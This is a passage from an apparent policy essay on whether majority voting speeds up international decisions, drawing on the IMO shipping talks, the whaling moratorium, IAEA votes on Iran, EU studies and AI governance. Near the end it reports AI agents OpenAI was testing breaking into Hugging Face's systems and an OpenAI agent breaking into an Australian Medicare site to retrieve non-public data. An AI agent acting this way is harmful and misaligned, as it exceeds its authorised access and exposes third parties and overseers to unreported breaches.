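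The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warned that governments might weaken the earlier agreement in pursuit of consensus. They have already moved from a levy on all emissions to a charge on emissions above two limits, and now to an outline with no agreed limits. Even the outline does not yet have consensus. Tonga said the outline only postponed the main arguments until the next session, and Tuvalu's foreign minister spoke of going to the International Court of Justice. Negotiators will return to the text in April 2027. The original framework can technically still be adopted, but Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) described this as increasingly unlikely.

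### Too few votes, or too little will?

The April 2025 vote, with 80 percent in favour, would have been enough to adopt the framework if the same states could have voted on adoption that day. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported that some states that had backed the framework in April changed sides and voted to adjourn in October.

Suppose the 49 states that wanted to continue in October had all voted for adoption, and the 21 abstainers had abstained again. The framework would then have passed only if at least 33 of the other 57 states had abstained or at least 22 of them had voted yes. This calculation is rough because not all of these states were parties to the annex, but it suggests that supporters were well short of two thirds. Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, likewise concluded that neither side was going to get a winning majority.

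Two thirds of the votes might not have been enough either. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 percent of the world's tonnage, so with a few other large registries they could have stopped the framework by objecting after its adoption. Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework*, citing the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, reported that states with well over half of the tonnage had moved away from their April position. Many of them planned to abstain, however, and might not have objected later.

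The evidence for December 2026 is less clear because nobody counted. Carbon Brief reported that most parties still supported the framework, but "most" can mean anything from just over half to nearly all. The annex had 111 parties by then, according to Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework* (2026). If all of them had voted, 74 would have had to vote yes.

The committee could still vote. At its spring session it passed another matter by roll call, 59 votes to 3, according to IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* (2026). A simple majority could also have confirmed the special session for 4 December, and supporters could have used it to get their vote if they had been confident of two thirds.

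The framework's supporters were probably reluctant to vote partly because they doubted they had enough votes. A failed vote would have been worse for them than a postponement because it could have ended the framework. They lacked a sufficient majority in October 2025 and may still have lacked one by December 2026, when they were unwilling to test their support with a vote. American pressure helps explain both the lack of a majority and the reluctance to vote, because governments that fear punishment may change their vote or prefer not to cast one.

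### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. A change to the limits needs three quarters of the votes cast for or against, and members can opt out by objecting within 90 days. Proposals to suspend commercial whaling had failed several times before 1982. Between the mid-1970s and 1982, the commission's membership more than doubled, and most of the new members did not hunt whales.

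In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed three-quarters of the yes and no votes and got 78 percent, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted no. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Peru, Iceland, Brazil and South Korea voted against it. The first four lodged objections, so the moratorium did not legally bind them.

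Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan took longer, and it gave way because of two American laws rather than the vote itself. Under these laws, a country that undermined the commission's work could lose its right to fish in American waters and to sell fish in the United States. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection if the United States did not impose these penalties, and it ended its commercial hunt in 1988. American economic power thus helped to enforce a majority decision, though four decades later the same kind of power helped to break up the majority for the shipping framework.

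Japan had another way to continue whaling. The treaty lets members issue themselves permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan began an Antarctic research programme in 1987 and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme then running in the Antarctic was not for purposes of scientific research, but Japan started a new one the following year.

Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium. Iceland had not objected, so it could not do the same. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

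In September 2018 Japan asked the International Whaling Commission to allow limited commercial whaling again. It lost by 41 votes to 27, announced in December that it would leave, and did so on 30 June 2019. Its whalers resumed commercial hunting the next day, but only in Japan's own waters, and the Antarctic hunt stopped. Japan's commercial quotas have been lower than the roughly 600 whales a year it had been killing for research.

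So the losing governments used every way around the moratorium that the treaty offered, and one large member eventually left. Yet commercial and research whaling together fell from more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s to about 2,000 or fewer. The vote was only part of the reason, since the commission had already been cutting its quotas, there were far fewer whales left to catch, and demand for the meat was falling. But whaling governments fought the moratorium for decades, which they would probably not have done if it had made no difference to them.

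Supporters of the moratorium on commercial whaling needed three quarters of the votes to introduce it, and the whaling countries need the same share to end it. The moratorium would therefore stay in force even if a simple majority voted to restore quotas.

### The atomic agency's vote on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its board has 35 member states and decides most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast. For years, the agency's inspectors had asked Iran to explain traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared to it.

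On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, its first such finding against the country in almost 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. It passed by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against, 11 members abstaining and two not voting. Iran had no seat on the board, so it could not vote.

Iran called the resolution political and announced the same day that it would open a new enrichment site and install more advanced centrifuges at its existing Fordow plant. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The law took effect on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left two days later.

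The bombing is a more obvious cause of the agency's loss of access to Iran than the vote. Israel had prepared its attack long before the board met, and the parliament acted after the strikes. Iran's announcement of 12 June is better evidence of the vote's effect, because it came before the war and fits an earlier pattern. In June 2022, when the board criticised Iran by 30 votes to 2, Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras.

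The board's vote put a legal finding on record and strengthened the case for sanctions. The board could also have reported Iran to the UN Security Council, cut off technical help, or recommended that the agency's full membership suspend Iran's privileges. But it could not send inspectors into a building without Iran's permission. The Security Council has greater powers, but Russia and China, which had both voted no, can veto its resolutions.

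Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 through an earlier Security Council resolution, not through the board's vote. A clause in the resolution let them trigger the sanctions' automatic return unless the Council decided otherwise. In November the board voted again, by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium. In response, Iran declared void its September agreement with the agency on resuming inspections.

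### The cases side by side

| Vote | Who lost | What they could do | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the shipping framework, April 2025 (63–16) | Saudi Arabia, Russia and other mostly oil-producing states | Oppose adoption, win over other voters, or object later | No. Governments postponed adoption and began work on a weaker text |
| Adjourn the shipping session, October 2025 (57–49) | States that wanted to continue, including most of the EU | Wait, or make regional rules | Yes. The session had still not resumed in December 2026 |
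| Stop commercial whaling, 1982 (25–7) | Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and four others | Object, hunt under research permits, or leave | Largely. It is still in force and whaling is far below its earlier level |
| Find Iran in breach, June 2025 (19–3) | Russia, China and Burkina Faso on the board; Iran, which had no vote | Iran could reduce cooperation; Russia and China could veto new action in the Security Council | The finding stood, but Iran did not do what the board asked |

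The adjournment held most easily because it required nobody to do anything. The moratorium needed whaling countries to keep their ships in port, and it worked best where another state could punish them for refusing. The finding on Iran needed Iran's cooperation to have much practical effect, and the board had little to offer Iran or threaten it with. The theory of defection fits these differences better than the size of the majorities does. The board's 19 to 3 vote was more lopsided than the whaling vote, but it changed the target's behaviour less.

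The whaling treaty's exceptions may also have helped the moratorium survive. A government that could object to the ban or issue its own research permits had less reason to leave, and Japan stayed for 37 years after losing the vote. But countries continued to kill whales under both exceptions.

### Why bad results do not prove that voting failed

Governments tend to vote only after they have failed to agree, so the disputes that reach a vote are harder than the rest. The losers in these cases threatened, obstructed or left, but that doesn't show that voting was the cause.

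Suppose a body makes 100 decisions. Members settle 90 easy ones by consensus and carry out all but five. They vote on the other ten, which are bitter disputes, and carry out only four. The failure rate is then 60 percent for voting and less than 6 percent for consensus. But if members had kept looking for consensus on those ten disputes, they might have carried out only two of the decisions, in which case voting doubled the number carried out.

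It is fairer to compare a vote with what would otherwise have happened in the same dispute. Without the 1982 vote, the whaling countries would have had no reason to accept a moratorium that year. The IAEA's board could not have found Iran in breach by consensus, because Russia and China would have objected. In the shipping talks, governments tried both methods within 20 months. A vote in October 2025 delayed the talks by a year, and when governments avoided a vote in December 2026, they lost at least several more months and part of the substance.

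Selection can also make voting look more effective than it would be if members used it on every dispute. Supporters of a proposal usually call a vote when they expect to win, so many proposals with too little backing never reach one. Saudi Arabia was an exception in April 2025, when it requested a vote it was likely to lose.

Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing proposals that narrowly passed with similar ones that narrowly failed, because the disputes behind them should be about equally bitter. The whaling commission's record contains a few such pairs, since proposals like the 1982 moratorium failed in earlier years. Most bodies that can bind their members vote too rarely to provide even a few.

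## Does majority voting make decisions faster?

An international decision takes time at several stages. People have to notice the problem and draft a response. Governments then bargain over the draft and adopt it. After that, the decision must take legal effect, and governments or companies must carry it out.

The power to decide by majority mainly speeds up bargaining and adoption, because supporters can stop negotiating once they have enough votes. It may also affect drafting and compliance indirectly, since drafters can be bolder if they need only two thirds of the votes, and outvoted governments may be slower to comply. But it does little to shorten the time people need to recognise a problem. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later.

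Suppose a decision takes 24 months from first draft to legal effect, including eight months of bargaining. If majority voting cut the bargaining by three quarters, the whole process would still take 18 months.

### The shortest possible timetables

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an adjustment takes about a year however quickly the parties vote, because it requires six months' notice before a meeting and another six months before it takes effect. The parties can shorten only the second period.

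The parties also normally meet only once a year. If a majority vote let them finish bargaining in five months instead of ten, they might still adopt the text at the same annual meeting.

MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, is slower to amend. Governments must circulate an amendment six months before they consider it. Under tacit acceptance, they then have at least ten months to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends.

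| | Notice before adoption | Wait after adoption | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | 6 months | normally 6 months | about 12 months |
| ICAO standard | no fixed period in Article 90 | 3 months | 3 months |
| MARPOL amendment | 6 months | 16 months | 22 months |

ICAO's minimum is short, but it usually takes about two years to develop and adopt a standard. ICAO can act faster on dangerous cargo because its Council can amend the detailed instructions itself. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect 39 days later.

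Most of these waiting periods apply whether governments vote or not. Voting can save only the time between when enough governments support a text to pass it and when the last objector gives way. When the ozone parties met in 2007 to bring forward the end of HCFCs, a vote on the first day would have saved them four days of talks. A vote six years before, when someone first suggested an earlier date, would have failed, because developing countries strongly opposed the idea and its supporters could not have won without them.

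The waiting periods can also give opponents time to break up a majority, as they did with the Net-Zero Framework for shipping in 2025.

### How long do EU laws take?

The European Union is the best place to measure how a voting rule affects the speed of decisions. Its treaties require unanimity on some subjects and a qualified majority on others, and its records give the dates of thousands of proposals and decisions.

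*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) explains why the voting rule should affect how quickly ministers decide. Suppose seven ministers prefer policies at points 1 to 7 on a line, one at each point. Under unanimity, they cannot change any existing policy between 1 and 7, because a move in either direction would make at least one minister worse off. If five votes are enough, they are stuck only when the existing policy lies between 3 and 5. If it lies at 2, for instance, the five ministers at points 3 to 7 would vote to move it to the right. Ministers can escape a deadlock by offering each other money or concessions on other subjects, but bargaining over these takes time.

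To test this, Schulz and König collected 5,183 proposals for binding EU laws from 1984 to 1994. Ministers had decided 3,708 of them by the end of 1995, and the median wait was 156 days. Their calculation used survival analysis, a method that can include proposals still awaiting a decision. Leaving these out would have removed many of the slowest proposals.

Proposals that needed unanimity took about 4.8 times as long as those that ministers could pass by majority. This estimate allows for the subject, the type of law, the year and the role of the European Parliament. Giving the Parliament a formal role made a proposal take 3.9 times as long.

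EU reforms often introduced majority voting together with a larger role for the Parliament. By these estimates, a proposal that took 483 days under unanimity would take 100 days under majority voting alone. With both majority voting and the Parliament's involvement, it would take 386 days, only a fifth less than under unanimity.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the voting rule, because governments tend to keep unanimity for the subjects they find most sensitive. A 1984 proposal on exemptions from value added tax took 3,626 days to decide. Tax proposals need unanimity in the EU, but they might take years under any voting rule. Schulz and König controlled for broad subject areas, but not for how controversial each proposal was.

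Their simpler comparison, without these adjustments, suggests that majority voting gave proposals a much better chance of adoption only during roughly the first 300 days. Once a proposal had waited longer than that, its chances were about the same under either rule.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) covers 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995, all for directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law. Directives tend to be more contentious than the routine farm and trade rules that make up much of the EU's output.

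Majority voting cut the time to adoption by 74 percent for proposals made before 1979, but by only 13 percent for later ones. The table shows the estimated times, with unanimity in the earlier period set at 100.

| Date of proposal | Unanimity | Qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | 100 | 26 |
| From 1979 | 138 | 120 |

Golub attributes the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and spent years fighting over her country's payments to the Community budget. This is plausible, but the calculation only compares proposals made before and after the start of that year, so it cannot separate Thatcher's influence from that of the recession or anything else that changed at about the same time.

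For largely the same years, Schulz and König found that unanimity took almost five times as long, while Golub found only a small difference. The samples explain some of this gap. More than two thirds of the proposals in Schulz and König's data concerned agriculture or external trade, and directives made up less than a fifth of the EU's laws. The controls also differed, with Schulz and König allowing for the subject of each proposal and Golub for the backlog of pending proposals and the entry of new member states.

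The exact figures are not very reliable. Golub's *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-Making* (2007) found serious problems with the methods of all four earlier studies that had used survival analysis. In a corrected model, majority voting still sped up decisions on the most important types of law, while very divided preferences and more power for the Parliament slowed them down.

König (2007) studied all proposals made between 1984 and 1999 and reached a similar conclusion about majority voting, but found that the Parliament caused only a modest delay. Lawmaking became slower over the period even though majority voting helped. Häge (2012) noted that studies with different samples and methods agreed that majority voting speeds up decisions and the Parliament's involvement slows them down. Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2025) found that giving the Parliament more power added more time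 than dropping consensus among ministers saved.

The speed advantage of majority voting may also have faded. Among 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019, the voting rule had no detectable effect after 2004 on how long adoption took. By then ministers could pass most directives by majority, so there were fewer directives that required unanimity to compare them with.

### Can a vote save time if nobody calls it?

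All these studies compare proposals by the voting rule that applied to them, whether or not ministers held a contested vote. Since ministers usually reach consensus even when they could vote, much of the time saved must come from knowing that a vote is possible.

Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, tested this for the 1970s, when governments had supposedly abandoned majority voting under the Luxembourg Compromise. At a summit in Paris in December 1974, the heads of government renounced the practice of requiring unanimous consent on every question. If the compromise had made majority voting useless, proposals subject to majority voting should have moved faster after the summit.

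Among 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, those that ministers could pass by majority were, unexpectedly, already moving faster before the summit than those that needed unanimity. Ministers adopted pending directives at about five times the rate under majority voting as under unanimity. For regulations, which apply directly in every country, the rate was 43 percent higher. The summit made no clear difference to these advantages.

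This is good evidence that the power to decide by majority can speed up talks even when governments seldom use it openly. It also weakens the common view that the Luxembourg Compromise paralysed the Community. In a review prepared for the summit, the European Commission found only five proposals that governments were improperly blocking by threatening a veto.

A dispute over import duties shows how the threat of a vote might speed up a decision, and how governments could avoid voting. In April 1975 the Commission proposed lower duties on fish and other foods under a treaty article that allowed majority voting. Ireland opposed several of the cuts. A Commission official wrote that Ireland was isolated and that the prospect of a vote had sped up agreement.

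The archives show, however, that both objectors won concessions. Ireland gave way on some kinds of salmon, but the final duties on mackerel and herring were 15 and 12 percent, instead of the 12 and 8 percent the Commission had proposed. The Commission also dropped bitter oranges, which Italy wanted to protect. Ministers then adopted the law under a different article, which required unanimity. The law took 63 days from proposal to adoption.

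Ministers often changed a proposal's legal basis so that it required unanimity. They did this to 19 of the 21 farm tariff proposals that the Commission had based on majority voting. Golub and Ovádek classified each proposal by the rule the Commission had first suggested, so some of the cases they counted as majority voting ended up requiring unanimity.

### Output in 30 organisations

Few other organisations have records good enough to show how long each decision takes. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, instead counted how many decisions 30 organisations made each year from 1980 to 2011. They compared each organisation's output with its own output in earlier years, since the EU makes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen.

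Organisations with stronger majority powers increased their output more over the long run. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for majority decision-making (from 0.12 to 0.37 on the study's scale) raised the index of output by 0.14, where 1 means no change from the past average. The index uses logarithms, so this does not mean 14 percent more decisions. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, which corresponded to about 120 extra decisions.

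The short-run effect was much less clear. When an organisation that already relied heavily on majority decisions expanded their use, its output tended to rise soon afterwards, but a similar change in organisations dominated by consensus tended to reduce output at first. Members may need time to get used to a new rule, although the data do not show whether this is why.

Sommerer and colleagues found no significant effect from the number of members or from how divided they were. This is surprising, because both should make agreement harder. An earlier conference draft by two of the same researchers, Sommerer and Tallberg's *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (2016), did find these effects. It counted the decisions made by 20 organisations from 1980 to 2015. Organisations with more members, or more divided members, made fewer decisions. Division reduced the number more when the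 rules required unanimity, while a large membership reduced it more under majority rule.

The 2021 article has a larger sample and controls for more differences between organisations, so its results deserve more weight. But the disagreement suggests that the estimated effects of membership and division depend heavily on which organisations researchers include and how they measure output.

The number of decisions a body makes is also a poor measure of its speed. A body could double its output by splitting each resolution in two, or spend three years on one treaty that matters more than everything else it does. And the data describe the written rules, so they are little help in understanding organisations such as the WTO, whose members hardly use their voting rights.

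### Three emergency votes in the EU

Averages over thousands of laws may not predict how long a law takes in an emergency. Between 2010 and 2021, EU laws under the ordinary procedure took an average of 586 days from proposal to signature. In *Time is of the essence*, Kirpsza studied 599 controversial laws that ministers and the Parliament adopted jointly between 1999 and 2009, and found that urgent ones passed faster.

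In the three cases below, ministers decided by qualified majority within about two weeks of the Commission's proposal.

| | Refugee relocation, 2015 | Saving gas, 2022 | Russian assets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 9 September | 20 July | 3 December |
| Adoption | 22 September | Political agreement on 26 July, formal adoption on 5 August | 12 December |
| Days | 13 | 6 to agreement, 16 to adoption | 9 |
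| Voted against | Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia | Hungary and Poland at formal adoption | Hungary, Slovakia |

The 2015 decision required governments to take in 120,000 asylum seekers who had arrived in Italy and Greece, in addition to 40,000 under an earlier scheme. Hungary took nobody, the Czech Republic took 12 people and Slovakia took 16. Romania, which had also voted no, took several hundred. Governments relocated only about 35,000 people under the two schemes combined.

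Being outvoted only partly explains these failures. Poland had voted yes, but a new government took office two months later and relocated nobody. Many other countries that voted yes took far fewer people than planned, and Italy and Greece were slow to process applicants. The vote got the decision adopted in 13 days but did not ensure that reluctant governments carried it out.

The gas law asked countries to use 15 percent less gas than usual during the following winter, after Russia cut its supplies. The target was voluntary, but ministers could make it compulsory in an emergency. During six days of talks, they added exemptions for islands and for countries with poor connections to the European gas network. They also took over the Commission's power to declare an emergency. Only Hungary opposed the agreement on 26 July. Poland, which argued that the law needed unanimity, also voted no at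 formal adoption.

The EU's gas use fell by about 18 percent between August 2022 and March 2023. High prices and mild weather probably caused much of the drop, so it doesn't show that anyone cut back because of the law. The target also remained voluntary, so the outvoted governments had little to disobey.

In December 2025 EU ministers extended the freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets for as long as the economic emergency lasted. Until then, the EU had renewed the freeze every six months by unanimity, which gave Hungary and Slovakia repeated chances to block it. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium, so Hungary and Slovakia had to do very little to carry out the decision.

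The next decision required much more from Belgium. The Commission wanted to use the immobilised assets to finance a loan to Ukraine, and had designed the plan so that a qualified majority could approve it. Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if the plan went wrong. At a summit on 18 and 19 December, the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion together rather than outvote Belgium, and exempted the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia from the cost. Belgium would have had to carry out the Commission's plan, whereas the leaders had hardly needed help from the two governments they had outvoted earlier.

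Majority voting was also not the only reason these three decisions were fast. All three used emergency articles of the treaties, under which ministers do not need the Parliament's approval. Getting that approval usually takes months.

EU governments can act quickly under unanimity too, if they agree. They adopted one set of sanctions on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 4 May, the Commission proposed banning Russian oil, but Hungary held out for an exemption for oil arriving by pipeline, and governments did not adopt the ban until 3 June. A majority vote could probably have saved much of that month, though Hungary would still have been using oil from the pipeline.

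### What supports majority voting in the EU?

The EU can use majority votes more safely than most international bodies because its members have agreed to obey a common court. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the refugee decision in that court, arguing in part that national leaders had promised to settle relocation by consensus. In 2017 the court rejected the challenge, ruling that leaders could not replace the treaty's voting rule with a political promise.

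The court was much less useful for getting quick compliance. In April 2020, more than two years after the relocation scheme had ended, it ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken their obligations.

The EU's shared budget gives its court's rulings more force. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum seekers. When Hungary didn't pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. A government could escape such penalties by leaving the Union, but it would lose those funds and its membership of the single market. Governments therefore have a lot to lose by defecting, as Maggi and Morelli's theory requires.

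Other bodies have some of these supports. The ozone treaty restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and its Multilateral Fund pays developing countries that comply. But the treaty has no court that can fine a government, and a party can withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

The EU also has permanent staff to draft proposals, and its members' ambassadors meet every week. If bargaining takes three weeks less, the EU can adopt the text three weeks earlier. A body that meets once a year would often have to wait for its next meeting anyway.

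The EU evidence therefore applies best to the speed of bargaining and adoption in bodies that meet often and whose members believe a vote is possible. It is a much weaker guide to how soon a decision will have practical effect. If a decision depends on action by outvoted states and nobody can compel them, a vote may only move the delay from negotiation to compliance.

### Fast decisions without a count

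On 9 March 2022, 13 days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the IMF's Executive Board approved a $1.4 billion emergency loan to Ukraine. Russia had its own director on the Board, but with less than 3 percent of the votes it could not have stopped the loan. The Fund announced the approval without publishing a vote count.

The Board could act quickly mainly because members had paid in their money years before and the Fund already had an emergency loan for such cases, with fewer conditions than an ordinary programme. The staff could prepare the request, and nobody had to wait for parliaments to approve the decision. The possibility of a vote probably helped too, because members who objected knew they could be outvoted.

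Personal relations between ambassadors may also affect how fast an organisation decides. In *Time to React* (2014), the political scientist Heidi Hardt studied how quickly the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) responded to crises with peace operations. Hardt interviewed ambassadors at all four and concluded that close informal relations between them helped to explain why some organisations responded faster than others. Ambassadors who trust each other can find out privately what a government will accept, before anyone takes a public position that is hard to abandon.

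This could explain large differences in speed between bodies that all normally decide by consensus. But it is hard to prove with only four organisations. Ambassadors may get on better where their governments already agree, and those who describe a quick decision may overestimate their own part in it. Good relations also cannot replace instructions from home. The OSCE's ambassadors in Vienna meet almost every week, but in March 2022 they could not extend its monitoring mission in Ukraine because Russia refused.

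## Would a majority power speed up decisions in an AI crisis?

In the EU's emergencies, quick votes achieved most when the outvoted governments had little to do afterwards. An AI crisis would often require more of the outvoted governments, because the countries most likely to lose a vote on restricting AI host the companies and data centres, and only they can carry out the restriction. A majority power could still speed up some decisions, but no worldwide body has one it could use on AI if the United States or China objected.

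### Who can bind states on AI today?

EU members can pass binding laws on AI by qualified majority. Their 2024 AI Act applies to any company that offers AI products in the EU. The European Commission can fine the developer of a large general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and take the model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from training the model in Texas.

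The UN Security Council can bind every UN member with nine of its 15 votes, unless one of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoes the decision. The Council has debated AI since 2023 without imposing any duties on states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, has drawn up a convention on AI that other countries may also join. Amendments to the convention take effect only after every party has accepted them.

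A majority in the General Assembly can act without the great powers, though mostly by making recommendations. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of scientists to assess AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can regulate anyone. Governments and others are to discuss the panel's report at the dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 (UN General Assembly, 2025).

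Even so, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote on 12 February 2026, with 117 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had asked for the vote, calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Mexico regretted the vote, as did Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China. The experts' three-year terms began the same day. The American objection did not delay the panel, because it could start work without American help.

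The Assembly's members agree much less about what the UN should do next. In November 2026 its economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and the EU objected. The EU had welcomed the panel in February but complained that this draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. The draft got 58 percent of the yes and no votes, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

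China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that it began in July 2026 with 29 signatories. Whatever its voting rule, it cannot bind countries that have not joined.

Governments regard AI as important. At the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump used the same debate to reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks.

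Trump repeated his opposition at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports differ on whether he said "robust" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026) or "globalist" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). The difference matters for American law, since opposing robust regulation would rule out strict rules at home too. In either case, his government opposes the kind of body that could outvote it. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

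Britain is trying for a political agreement instead of a new authority. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
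- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

The announcement contains no voting rule or means of enforcement. The G20 has no founding treaty and works by consensus, so governments could break the compact without breaching international law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

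### Who has to carry out an emergency decision?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that a local failure could spread across borders and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

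In a worse incident of this kind, governments might want to send in inspectors, make companies share what they know, or stop a company from training a more powerful model.

| Decision | Who must act | If one government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Share data about an incident | The company that has the records, and the government that can compel it | Other countries can still share theirs, but they may lack the records that matter most |
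| Admit inspectors | The country where the laboratory or data centre is, and the company that runs it | Nobody can inspect that site |
| Halt a training run | The company, and every country where it is using computers for the run | The run continues, and rivals that stopped have a reason to start again |

Sharing data still does some good when a few countries stay out, as does cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. But a halt meant to prevent any company from building a system nobody can control may fail if even one country carries on. Maggi and Morelli's assumption that a proposal fails unless everyone takes part is therefore fairly realistic for a halt, at least among the countries with enough computers to build such a system.

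To be effective, a halt would need the few countries that have most of the computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had tracked, and China about 15 percent. If every other country voted for a halt and those two refused to take part, the decision would pass by a large majority but cover only about 10 percent of that computing power.

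The other countries would have some leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories make most of those chips. If a country ignored a vote, a few governments could slow the growth of its computing power by cutting off supplies, but they could not stop a training run on chips already installed.

A treaty could require a majority of computing power as well as of states, much as the original Montreal Protocol counted chemical consumption. On Epoch AI's figures, requiring half of the computing power would let the United States block any decision alone, but the others could outvote China. To give China a veto too, the treaty would have to require more than 85 percent. Those are the two countries whose cooperation matters most, but if both had a veto, either could delay a decision indefinitely, and the rule would save time only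 by preventing smaller countries from doing the same.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

A vote also cannot speed up a decision before anyone knows that one is needed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency, then got into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

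Emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament show what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office heard about it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

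OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It may have found it before 12 August, in which case it took less time to notice the breach and longer to report it. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They took four more days to confirm that the site had the weakness OpenAI described.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach, he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). But 92 days could have been far too long with a more dangerous agent.

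Once the breach had happened, no voting rule would have shortened any of these stages, but a reporting duty adopted beforehand might have. A requirement that OpenAI notify the government within a day of recording the breach would have saved 28 of the 92 days. Most of the delay would have remained, because OpenAI needed up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done. Governments could adopt such a reporting duty before an emergency, by majority or by consensus.

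### Would outvoted governments comply?

In Maggi and Morelli's theory, an outvoted government complies if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from defecting now. An AI crisis could change both gains.

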